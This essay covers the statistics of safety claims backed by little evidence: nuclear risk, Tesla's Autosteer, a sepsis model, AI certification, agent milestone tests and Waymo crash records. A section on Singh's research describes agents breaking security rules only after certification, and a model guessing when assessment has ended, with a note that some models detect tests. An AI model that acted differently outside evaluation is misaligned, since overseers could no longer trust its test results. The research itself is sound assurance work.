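The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent three years on the work. By then, American commercial reactors of the types studied had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record gives a 95% upper bound of one melt in 67 reactor-years, which is 300 times the study's estimate.

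Rasmussen's team knew this and wrote that they had to estimate the risks rather than measure them. They used event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and follow each possible sequence of events, depending on which safety systems work. To find the chance that a system would fail, they used fault trees, which break its failure down into combinations of failed pumps, stuck valves and operator errors. Records existed for many of those parts. The team multiplied and added the probabilities to estimate the chance of an event that had never happened at these plants.

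The method was new for a project of this size, and some people at the Atomic Energy Commission, which started the study, were uneasy. According to an American Nuclear Society history, one of them, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The summary that most people read reflected little of that unease. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and it rated an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors as no more likely than a meteorite strike killing as many.

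The NRC later asked a panel of seven to review Rasmussen's study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and the study a large advance on earlier attempts. They could not decide whether the estimates were too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated margins of error were too narrow. Data were missing for many components, some of the statistics were wrong, and Rasmussen's team had no good way to handle common-cause failures, where one event such as a fire disables several safety systems at once. The study also overstated the risk in some respects, because the calculation did not account for operators who improvise their way out of trouble. Lewis and colleagues also noted that an analyst can never prove that an event tree includes every way an accident could start.

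The NRC accepted the criticism. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement on 18 January 1979 in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. After that, NRC staff could send out the study only with the critical review attached.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, assuming that the 50 or so plants operating in 1975 had kept going. If the rate were one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then would have been about 2%. The accident was therefore substantial evidence that the estimated rate was too low, though one event can't show by how much.

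Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. But Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study that made the prediction did not cover. Leaving it out gives two accidents, and the chance of at least two in the same period would have been about 17%, which is unremarkable. Counting melted cores instead of accidents would raise the total, because three cores melted at Fukushima.

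They also suggest that the risk may at first have been ten times the prediction, since two of the accidents fell within the first 4,000 reactor-years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who picks the period after seeing when the accidents happened can make almost any rate look high.

So the estimate was perhaps three or four times too low, which is within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed either way on their accident probabilities. It was also much closer to the later record than the bound of one in 67, though a bound isn't a forecast. That is a respectable result for a first attempt to calculate the frequency of an event with no precedent at these plants. The later record also counts against critics who thought the study's estimates were too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued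 that they were most likely 12 times too high. If the core-melt rate had been 12 times lower than the study estimated, the chance of even two accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been only about 1 in 500.

Lewis and colleagues had still identified a real weakness. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because operators lacked instruments showing what was happening, and the study had not included that in its calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that no existing risk analysis covered. Benjamin and colleagues note that if only Fukushima counts as a known kind of accident, the rate for known kinds is one in 15,000, close to the prediction. But Rasmussen's team had presented their figure as the total for all core melts, and had said they were unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would change it much.

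### Tesla's Autosteer

The claim that Tesla's Autosteer made cars safer had a problem, but it wasn't too little driving. Autosteer is part of Tesla's Autopilot package and keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, investigated Autopilot. In January 2017 it announced that the crash rate of Tesla vehicles had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed, but it published no crash counts or mileage.

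Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, asked for the data in February 2017, got no decision, and sued in June. The government released the data in November 2018, 677 days after the announcement, and the firm reported its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA's counts looked ample, with 86 airbag-deployment crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles, or 39%. Taken at face value, the counts give a 95% interval of about 21% to 52% for the fall.

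To split a car's mileage into miles driven before and after installation, NHTSA needed the odometer reading at installation, which it didn't have for most cars. Tesla had supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, but often one or both were missing.

| What the records contained | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
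| The exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 | none counted | 32 | 41.5 million |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | none counted | 46 | 78.4 million |

In two of these groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes but no miles driven before Autosteer. Removing just those 18 crashes reduces the overall fall in the crash rate from 39% to 22%.

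The cars with a gap matter even more, because they drove about 58 million miles between the two readings and NHTSA counted none of those miles. The crash rate in this group fell by 77% if all the uncounted miles came after installation, and rose by about 60% if they all came before. The data don't show where the true change lies between those limits. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the uncounted miles belonged mostly to cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, so leaving those miles out inflated the earlier crash rate more than the later one.

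Only the 5,714 cars with exact readings, 13% of the total, allow a direct comparison. Their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This does not show that Autosteer caused the rise. With 96 crashes in all, the 95% interval runs from an increase of about 4% to one of about 140%. Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model to these cars, found, oddly, that cars driven further were less likely to crash, and suggested that even these records might not be accurate enough to rely on.

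Even exact mileage would not have shown whether Autosteer lowered the crash rate. Some of the miles driven before Autosteer was installed were also driven before Tesla enabled automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, and those features could have lowered the rate on their own. The crash rate after installation covered all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. Cars that were scrapped before they could receive Autosteer never entered the data. NHTSA could have compared the cars in its data with Teslas of the same model and year that never had Autopilot, but it had requested data only on cars that did.

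Insurance data supported a smaller benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute, whose findings Quality Control Systems Corp. cites, found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled and no significant change in injury claims. By May 2018 NHTSA was describing its own comparison as "cursory". Later work showed that nobody could get a reliable figure, in either direction, from the data behind the 40%, but it did not show that Autosteer was dangerous.

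### A sepsis model and AI medical devices

Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Company documents reported a 0.76 to 0.83 chance that the model would rank a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, a common measure of accuracy on which guessing would score 0.5.

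Hundreds of hospitals had the model before Andrew Wong and colleagues published a large independent test in 2021. The model scored 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The test covered one health system, and the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap between their results and Epic's. Sampling error can't explain why Epic's figures were wrong for patients in Michigan, because those figures came from 405,000 encounters and their margin of error would have been tiny.

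Some AI medical devices reach patients without a clinical safety figure. The US Food and Drug Administration clears most AI devices because they are similar enough to a device already on sale, and it often requires no new trial on patients. A developer with no clinical outcome data has no statistical basis for ruling out even a very high clinical failure rate. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at 950 AI devices that the agency had authorised by late 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had gone through little or no clinical evaluation.

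That last finding is suggestive at best. If most devices that stayed on the market had no clinical evaluation either, the lack of one wouldn't predict a recall. Whether a device is recalled also depends on how widely hospitals use it and how closely anyone monitors it, so recalls don't measure failure rates. A device that nobody monitors may never be recalled, however often it is wrong.

### Bell's telephone switches

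Ambitious targets are sometimes met. The Bell system required its telephone switches, the computers that route calls, to be out of service for no more than three minutes a year, an availability of about 99.9994%. Littlewood and Strigini note that the switches reportedly met the target, and use them as an example of complex software that proved highly reliable in service.

Bell could check its target of three minutes of outage per switch per year because it ran many switches. Watching one switch for a year would reveal little, since a single half-hour outage would use up ten years' allowance and most years might have no outage. A fleet of 1,000 switches would have a combined allowance of 50 hours a year, which is easy to measure. This evidence still came from switches already in operation. Littlewood and Strigini use the example to ask whether anyone could have justified the same confidence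 beforehand, and they conclude that for software this is rarely possible.

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours. The source cited for the switches' record dates from 1983, so it doesn't cover the years just before the failure. A switch that was down for all nine hours would have used 180 years' worth of its allowed downtime. The cause was a fault in a software update that AT&T had installed on its switches the month before. The earlier record may have been accurate for the earlier software. Every switch had the same fault, so they failed together, which an average over separate switches gives no reason to expect.

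### How the errors differ

The Shuttle managers put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, but 24 flights were far too few to support that figure. They weakened the estimate further by setting aside the one large record they had, on the grounds that a manned rocket must be safer.

NHTSA had enough driving, but some of the miles were missing from its denominator. This is harder for an outsider to notice than too little driving, because nobody could tell from the published percentage that miles were missing. Adding more cars with the same gaps would only have made the wrong answer look more precise.

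Epic's sample was large but did not represent the patients on whom hospitals would use the model. The Tesla data were also unrepresentative, though less so, because they left out cars scrapped early. The usual margin of error does not account for this bias in either case, because it covers only chance variation between samples from the same population.

Rasmussen's team and the officials who used a formula for O-ring erosion both trusted a model beyond its data. Rasmussen's fault trees were much better than the erosion formula. They rested on records for real components and came within a small factor of the later accident rate, while the formula did not fit even the data it was based on. But in both cases the danger came from something the model left out, so its margin of error could not account for it.

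These cases can't show how often figures based on little evidence mislead. Most of the cases are well known because something went wrong, and a claim that holds up rarely leads to a lawsuit or a presidential commission. If 1,000 organisations issued figures based on little evidence and 990 of the figures held up, the other ten would still provide plenty of examples.

Launch records are a little more systematic because they include the successes. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of three rocket families with the rates they would expect from known risks alone. The actual rate was about ten times higher than expected for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built in a great hurry, and three times higher for the American Atlas. For Delta there was almost no difference, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts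 that failed. Across these rockets and the Shuttle, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed the hidden faults that flights revealed. This suggests that a safety figure for a new design needs a much larger margin than one for a modest change to an old design, though four vehicles are too few to show how much larger.

A proper answer would require recording safety claims when people make them and following up on each one, whether or not anything went wrong. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the software profession had missed twenty years of chances to keep such records. Nobody was counting how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

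## When test results do not carry over to use

A count of trials supports a bound such as 3/n only under three conditions. The tester must draw the trials from the operational profile, so that each kind of situation comes up as often in the test as it will in use. The trials must be independent, and the system must stay the same during the test and afterwards. Epic's figures for its sepsis model did not meet the first condition.

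### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject this calculation for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that metal parts corrode and weaken with use, while a program contains its faults from the start and fails whenever the circumstances that trigger them recur. They suggest that a program's reliability is therefore either one or zero. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing of software, but the aviation guideline DO-178C does not accept it.

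The usual reply, which Daniels and Tudor quote from Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, is that the randomness is in the inputs, because nobody knows when a program will next receive one that makes it fail. A program may fail on the same requests every time, but if those requests make up one in 10,000 of the total and arrive unpredictably, the failures will also arrive unpredictably, at that rate. The same is true of a trained network, and a chatbot that picks its words partly at random adds a second source of randomness.

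The reply is sound, but it assumes that inputs arrive in the test as they do in use. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails the next day. Before that failure, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of one failure in 11,680 hours. Drawing 1,460 days at random, with replacement, from the four-year cycle would have given a 63% chance of including the leap day, which the 1,460 consecutive days left out. Running 1,000 copies over the same period would have produced 35 million hours without a failure, but still no test of the leap day.

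Another of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows, so it works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time. Short tests would never find this fault, however many were run, so a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours.

These are good arguments against careless sampling, but they don't rule out using probability, because a sample with the right dates and long enough runs would have caught both faults. Daniels and Tudor also make a practical point that is harder to answer. Identifying everything in a program's surroundings that it depends on is very difficult, and a tester who doesn't know that the date matters has no reason to vary it. Software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket failed on Ariane 5's first flight because the new rocket flew differently, and the rocket was lost.

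The counter also shows that a system can change without an update, because the program's stored data change while its code stays the same. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks can also change this way, so a test that starts it afresh each time provides little evidence of how it behaves after a month of use.

### Matching the test to use

Testers can still bound the failure rate in use when the test profile doesn't match it, provided they know how large the mismatch is. If no kind of situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. So 3,000 clean trials support a bound of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If users meet situations that the test left out completely, the clean trials put no limit on how often the system fails in those situations.

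Testers can also correct the result afterwards. In Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs, the tester who used 900 cats and 100 dogs could get the right answer by weighting the accuracy on cats and the accuracy on dogs by the true ratio of the two animals. The corrected result is less precise, because more than 40% of it depends on 100 dogs. It is about as precise as a result from 325 representative images.

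Wiesbrock prefers to draw representative tests from the start, and demonstrates this with a system that detects obstacles in front of driverless trains. Engineers list what a train can meet, such as kinds of weather, track, signals and people. They specify how common each is and how they depend on one another (for instance, it is usually warmer in summer). A program then works out how likely each combination is and draws test cases in those proportions. Many ordinary testing methods instead choose a small set of combinations that covers as much as possible. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate because it ignores how often each combination occurs.

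The weak point of this approach is the frequencies it relies on. A railway has records of its weather and traffic, but a new chatbot has no users yet, and some of its future users will try to defeat it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a guarantee on how many attacks a language model misses when it screens messages. The guarantee needs no assumption about what the messages look like, but it holds only if new messages come from the same distribution as the ones used to calculate it. A different mix of attacks or a different group of users can invalidate it, and it does not cover attackers who adapt. Attackers who find out what gets through will send more of it, so the mix is likely to shift toward attacks the model misses.

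### Levy and Perl's certificate

Levy and Perl's proposed certificate for AI systems also depends on a chosen range of inputs. The regulator first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of variation the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. An assessor then uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability within that range. The system gets its certificate only if the bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The tool needs no access to the network's internals, and both settings are public, so an outside body can repeat the test.

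The tool, gRoMA, starts with a random sample of images from one category, such as pedestrians, and keeps those the network classifies correctly. It makes many slightly altered copies of each image. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, directly or after a standard transformation, the tool uses the normal curve to calculate the probability that confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. It then averages this probability over the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

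The bound therefore covers only failures in which a small random disturbance makes the network misread an image it would otherwise have got right, and leaves out images the network gets wrong without any disturbance. A braking system that missed one pedestrian in 20 in undisturbed images could still earn a certificate, because the tool would discard those images before counting failures. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the chosen range, and they warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness within that range.

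Assuming a normal curve is a bigger problem. Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, borrowed from aviation. They report no measured bound for the system and do not say how many images make up an hour. The tail probability of a normal curve falls to 10⁻⁹ about six standard deviations from its centre. A few thousand altered copies provide no data that far out, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

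The reported checks are too coarse to show whether the tool's estimates are accurate enough for a limit of one in a billion. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1% of the exact values. In a test of a language model with typing errors in its input, the tool estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%, even though the scores were not normally distributed. That is impressive, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the limit.

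The margin for sampling error has the opposite fault, because it is far too wide. The tool uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the failure probability varies from image to image. To get the margin down to t with 99% confidence, it needs

n ≥ ln 100 / (2t²) images.

A limit of one in 1,000 requires at least 2.3 million images, while a direct test with no failures needs 4,603 trials. A limit of one in a billion requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, about 500 million times the number of trials a direct test needs. Levy and Perl acknowledge that these bounds are "notoriously conservative" and say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it for their own example.

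When the scores are not normally distributed, one proposal is to narrow or change the range of variation until they are, and to flag whatever remains uncertified. For a language model, that could mean testing substitutions of similar words instead of typing errors. But the range is supposed to describe real use, which includes typing errors, and assessors would be choosing it to suit the tool.

The first stage doesn't depend on any of this. A regulator could set a limit and an operational profile and then accept a plain count of failures on a representative sample. That count would include the pedestrians the network misses in good light.

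### Trials that are not independent

A thousand near-copies of one prompt provide about as much information as ten independent prompts if the correlation between their results is 0.1, and about as much as two if it is 0.5, according to the correction that Kaur uses. Near-copies show how stable a model's answer to one request is, but very little about its answers to other requests. Levy and Perl cite a study in which trivial changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%.

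Failures also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons. Inputs to a control system usually change gradually, so a car that enters conditions it handles badly will stay in them for a while. One error can corrupt the program's stored data and cause more errors. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

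In their study of a driving monitor, Salako and Muhammad treat each of the monitor's decisions as a trial, but say that independence is "only approximate, at best". In an invented log from the study, six consecutive decisions span about half a second, as the car goes from 24.6 to 20.9 metres away from a single object. The monitor intervenes once unnecessarily and, two decisions later, misses a real danger. At the same pace, the 50,000 decisions in their example would take less than an hour and a half of driving.

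To allow for clustering, Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknowns. One is x, the overall chance that a run of the program fails. The other is λ, the chance that a run fails if the previous run did. If runs are independent, λ equals x, and if failures cluster, λ is higher. A clean record only has to avoid the start of a cluster, and clusters start at a rate of about x(1 − λ). For rare failures, the chance of n clean runs is then close to e^(−nx(1−λ)), and the 95% upper bound is about

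3 / (n(1 − λ)).

If λ is 0.9, failures come in clusters of ten on average and the bound is ten times higher. A record of 30,000 runs without a failure then supports a bound of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000.

Nobody can estimate λ from a record with no failures. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes only the prior beliefs an assessor can justify and gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. They apply it to nuclear safety software and driverless cars, and find that a long record without failures can eventually lower the confidence an assessor can justify. They also find that in some cases a system that has failed a few times deserves more confidence than one that has never failed.

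A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor considers two descriptions of a system equally likely:

- It fails once in 10,000 runs, and the failures are independent.
- It fails once in 1,000 runs on average, but in rare clusters of about 1,000 failures each.

The chance of 10,000 clean runs is 37% if the first description is right and 99% if the second is. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of the first description, which is the better system, from 50% to 27%. A single isolated failure is about 30,000 times as likely under the first description, so it would make the better system almost certain. The numbers are artificial, but an assessor who seriously doubts independence is imagining something like the second description.

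Salako and Zhao conclude that assessors should check before testing whether their initial confidence is high enough for a good result to help. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, and that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

All this requires a log that shows whether failures came singly or together, not just totals. The log must also label each outcome correctly, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not allow for labelling mistakes.

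### Tasks with several steps

Some harms require an AI agent to complete several steps, and the bound then depends on what happens after a failed step. For example, a developer may want to know whether an agent could set up its own computing infrastructure. Agents rarely complete such tasks in tests, so in 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues divided the tasks into milestones. Testers start the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone and see whether it can pass. The agent's success is the dangerous outcome in these tests, so a clean record is one in which it never passes a milestone.

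In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what can be inferred from such a record about an agent that keeps trying. They reanalyse a task with four milestones. Two of Google's early Gemini models had each failed all ten runs at every milestone. They then calculate, with 97.5% classical confidence, how many attempts (each a single try at one milestone) a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

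The 40 failures in 40 tries limit how capable the agent could be. If it passes each milestone with probability p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%. At 8.8% each, the chance of four passes in a row is 0.0881⁴, about 1 in 16,600. The milestones could differ in difficulty, but equal probabilities give the highest chance of passing all four in a row.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four passes in a row. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a run could start, so the chance of completing the task is at most

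(B − 3) × 0.0881⁴.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation, which accounts for the attempts the agent wastes on failed runs, raises the limit to 185.

An agent that keeps every milestone it has passed needs only four passes, with any number of failures in between. If each attempt has an 8.8% chance of passing, the chance of at least four passes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record is enough to certify only ten attempts. An agent that saves its progress once, halfway through, can be certified for 20 attempts by the same method that gave 169. An agent with an 8.8% pass rate that kept all its progress would almost certainly complete the task within 169 attempts.

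Many real agents are closer to keeping their progress than to losing it, because when a later step fails they still have any file they wrote or password they obtained. The difference also grows with the number of attempts. To show with the same confidence that the chance of completing a four-milestone task is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean tries if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if failures erase none.

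All these figures rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use, whatever has happened so far, is never higher than its chance in the test. The test does not check this. An agent that reaches the third milestone by itself may have learned things on the way that an agent placed there has not. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work showing that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks. The agent could also improve with practice. Their model separately assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone.

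A shared cause could also make the assumption false. Suppose that in 8.8% of cases the target computer has outdated security software that makes every step easy, and that in all other cases the agent always fails. If each test used a fresh target, the agent would have an 8.8% chance at each milestone, as before. But it would complete the whole task on 8.8% of targets, in four attempts, instead of 1 in 16,600. Unless testers can rule out such a cause, ten tries at each of four milestones support a bound of about 9%, no stronger than 40 tries at the whole task would support.

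### Behaviour that changes after the test

A system can also behave well throughout a representative test and then change. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which an attacker leaves a system alone until it is certified and only then interferes. The test results are exactly as likely with the attacker as without one, so they provide zero bits of evidence, in Kaur's terms, about whether there is an attacker. A longer test doesn't help, because the attacker can wait. A different statistical test helps only if it also certifies fewer good systems.

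Singh tested this with AI agents doing simulated tasks. In each of 48 runs, an agent first completed 9, 12 or 16 tasks without interference, enough for a certificate that ruled out a violation rate of 30%. Singh then continued each run in two copies, which had the same four tasks but differed in whether there was interference. The agents broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with interference and in none of 191 without it. The certificate was lenient, but even a stricter one could correctly describe the behaviour in the test without predicting what an attacker would do next.

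Continued monitoring reduced violations. Singh added a monitor that permanently shut an agent down once it had broken too many rules. Over a planned 24 tasks, average violations fell from 12 to 3.8. But the agents got through only about 12 of those tasks, so the violation rate per task fell less, from 50% to about 31%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without interference.

In an earlier simulation of Singh's, the assessment procedure made 496,000 decisions about possible weaknesses in a system and never gave a false assurance, because it never issued a certificate. It needed at least 23 trials to clear a possible weakness and never ran more than 13 on any of them. The procedure therefore met its target of at most 5% false assurances but missed its target of certifying at least 80% of safe systems. Its error rate is informative only alongside the producer's risk, the chance of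 rejecting a good system, which was 100% here.

A system that can tell a test from ordinary use could change its behaviour without an outside attacker. Some language models can recognise tests, at least in some settings, and may behave differently in them. In another of Singh's experiments, a language model that controlled the interference had to guess from unreliable signals whether the assessment was over. On average, it put the probability that it was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused more violations with these signals than with pure noise, though the difference would not have been statistically significant if every missing result had counted against it.

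Singh had given that model an explicit goal of causing violations, so the experiment does not show that models do this unprompted. Singh also notes that recognising a test is different from exploiting it, and cites experiments in which recognition had little effect on behaviour. But where recognition does change behaviour, more trials of the same kind will only measure the model's behaviour under test more precisely.

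## Collecting outcomes: the record of driverless cars

Outcome data from ordinary use reflect a system's real operational profile, so they avoid many of the problems that make tests unrepresentative. But somebody has to notice and record each failure. Driverless cars show how well collecting such data can work. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. American regulators require it to report its crashes, and police records allow a comparison with human drivers.

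### From events to a rate

Collecting outcome data takes five steps: defining the event, recording the exposure, detecting the events, waiting for late ones and choosing a comparison.

Crash data needs a definition of "crash." In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not equipped for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV then tried to drive around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo compares itself with human drivers only on crashes in which something touches its car, because police records do not count untouched cars as part of a crash. That rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it leaves out harm that a badly stopped car causes to others.

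A tow is a useful sign of a severe crash for human drivers, but it can mislead for a driverless fleet, because companies send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. In the federal reports, a tow truck removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and removed the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted every tow as severe, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes counted as severe when Jang included only tows of the other vehicle.

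Mileage data is harder to find than crash data, because no federal rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In an example Waymo gives, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles of driving, though each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company counts the crashes of its own cars, so comparing its rate with crashes per mile for the whole population makes it look about twice as dangerous as it is. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

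The rules for reporting crashes are much stricter for driverless cars than for human drivers. Since 2021 an order from the federal regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Until June 2025 the order covered any contact that caused or allegedly caused any damage. California has had a similar rule for cars in testing since 2014. A human driver typically has to report a crash to police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even then. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries.

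### Missed and late outcomes

Suppose a developer learns of only a fraction s of a system's failures, and that chance decides which ones. The recorded failures then occur at s times the true rate, so

upper bound on the true rate = upper bound on the observed rate / s.

If users report one harmful answer in 20, a record that seems to limit failures to one in 10,000 conversations really limits them to one in 500. When two groups miss different shares of their failures, the correction to the ratio between their rates is

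true ratio = observed ratio × (s for the comparison group / s for the system).

An assessor can't determine s from the record alone and needs a second source. NHTSA's estimate for injury crashes uses insurance data and a national telephone survey. An assessor who is unsure of s should use the lowest plausible value.

Missing records distort a failure rate more than they distort some other kinds of analysis. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers progressively deleted reports of collisions with deer and moose. Their statistical model kept working until about 70% of the reports were gone, because such collisions cluster in a few places. A collision rate calculated from the remaining reports would have been too low by a factor of more than three.

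Changing the reporting rule partway through a record changes s. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of injury-free crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, unless the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something. Waymo (2025) explains that companies now have to report some types of minor crash more often than others, and that no human crash data matches this pattern. Waymo therefore stopped comparing its crash rate across all severities with that of human drivers. The change did not affect reports of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

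The same correction applies when some failures become known late. If 60% of the eventual failures are known so far, s is 0.6. An assessor can avoid estimating s by leaving out recent exposure, but the results are then older.

Many operators instead watch proxies while they wait for outcomes. These are things they can measure at once, such as changes in the system's inputs or scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested how well proxies replace outcomes on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset. A bank may not know for weeks whether a transaction was fraudulent, so Solozobov made artificial changes to the data and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected the change in every period when it altered the mix of transactions, but missed it when the transactions looked the same as before and only which ones were fraudulent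 had changed.

No proxy based only on inputs could have caught that second change, which is the kind fraudsters produce when they imitate ordinary purchases. Proxies can warn an operator that the operational profile has shifted and that older outcome data may no longer apply, but the operator can't conclude from steady proxies that the failure rate has stayed the same. Solozobov also scored how adequate the available evidence was. After 60 days without outcomes, the score was 0.42 when nothing had changed and 0.24 when the link between transactions and fraud had changed, so an operator in the second situation would have had weaker evidence without knowing it.

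### RAND's calculation

In 2016, when Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show how safe it was. *Driving to Safety* used American rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
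|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three. For the second, the margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96/√x as a share of the count, so a margin of 20% takes

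(1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events.

At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. With the mileage in the third row, a fleet that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test, and about 99 people would die during it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so each mileage for injuries is about one-seventieth as large.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by driving alone before releasing the cars. That still holds, although the fleets are now far larger. Waymo reported about 171 million driverless miles to the end of 2025, so it drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026. At that pace 275 million miles take about 16 months, and 11 billion still take 55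 years. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads as a taxi service, after the decision to release its cars. (An assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference can also give credit for evidence other than miles.)

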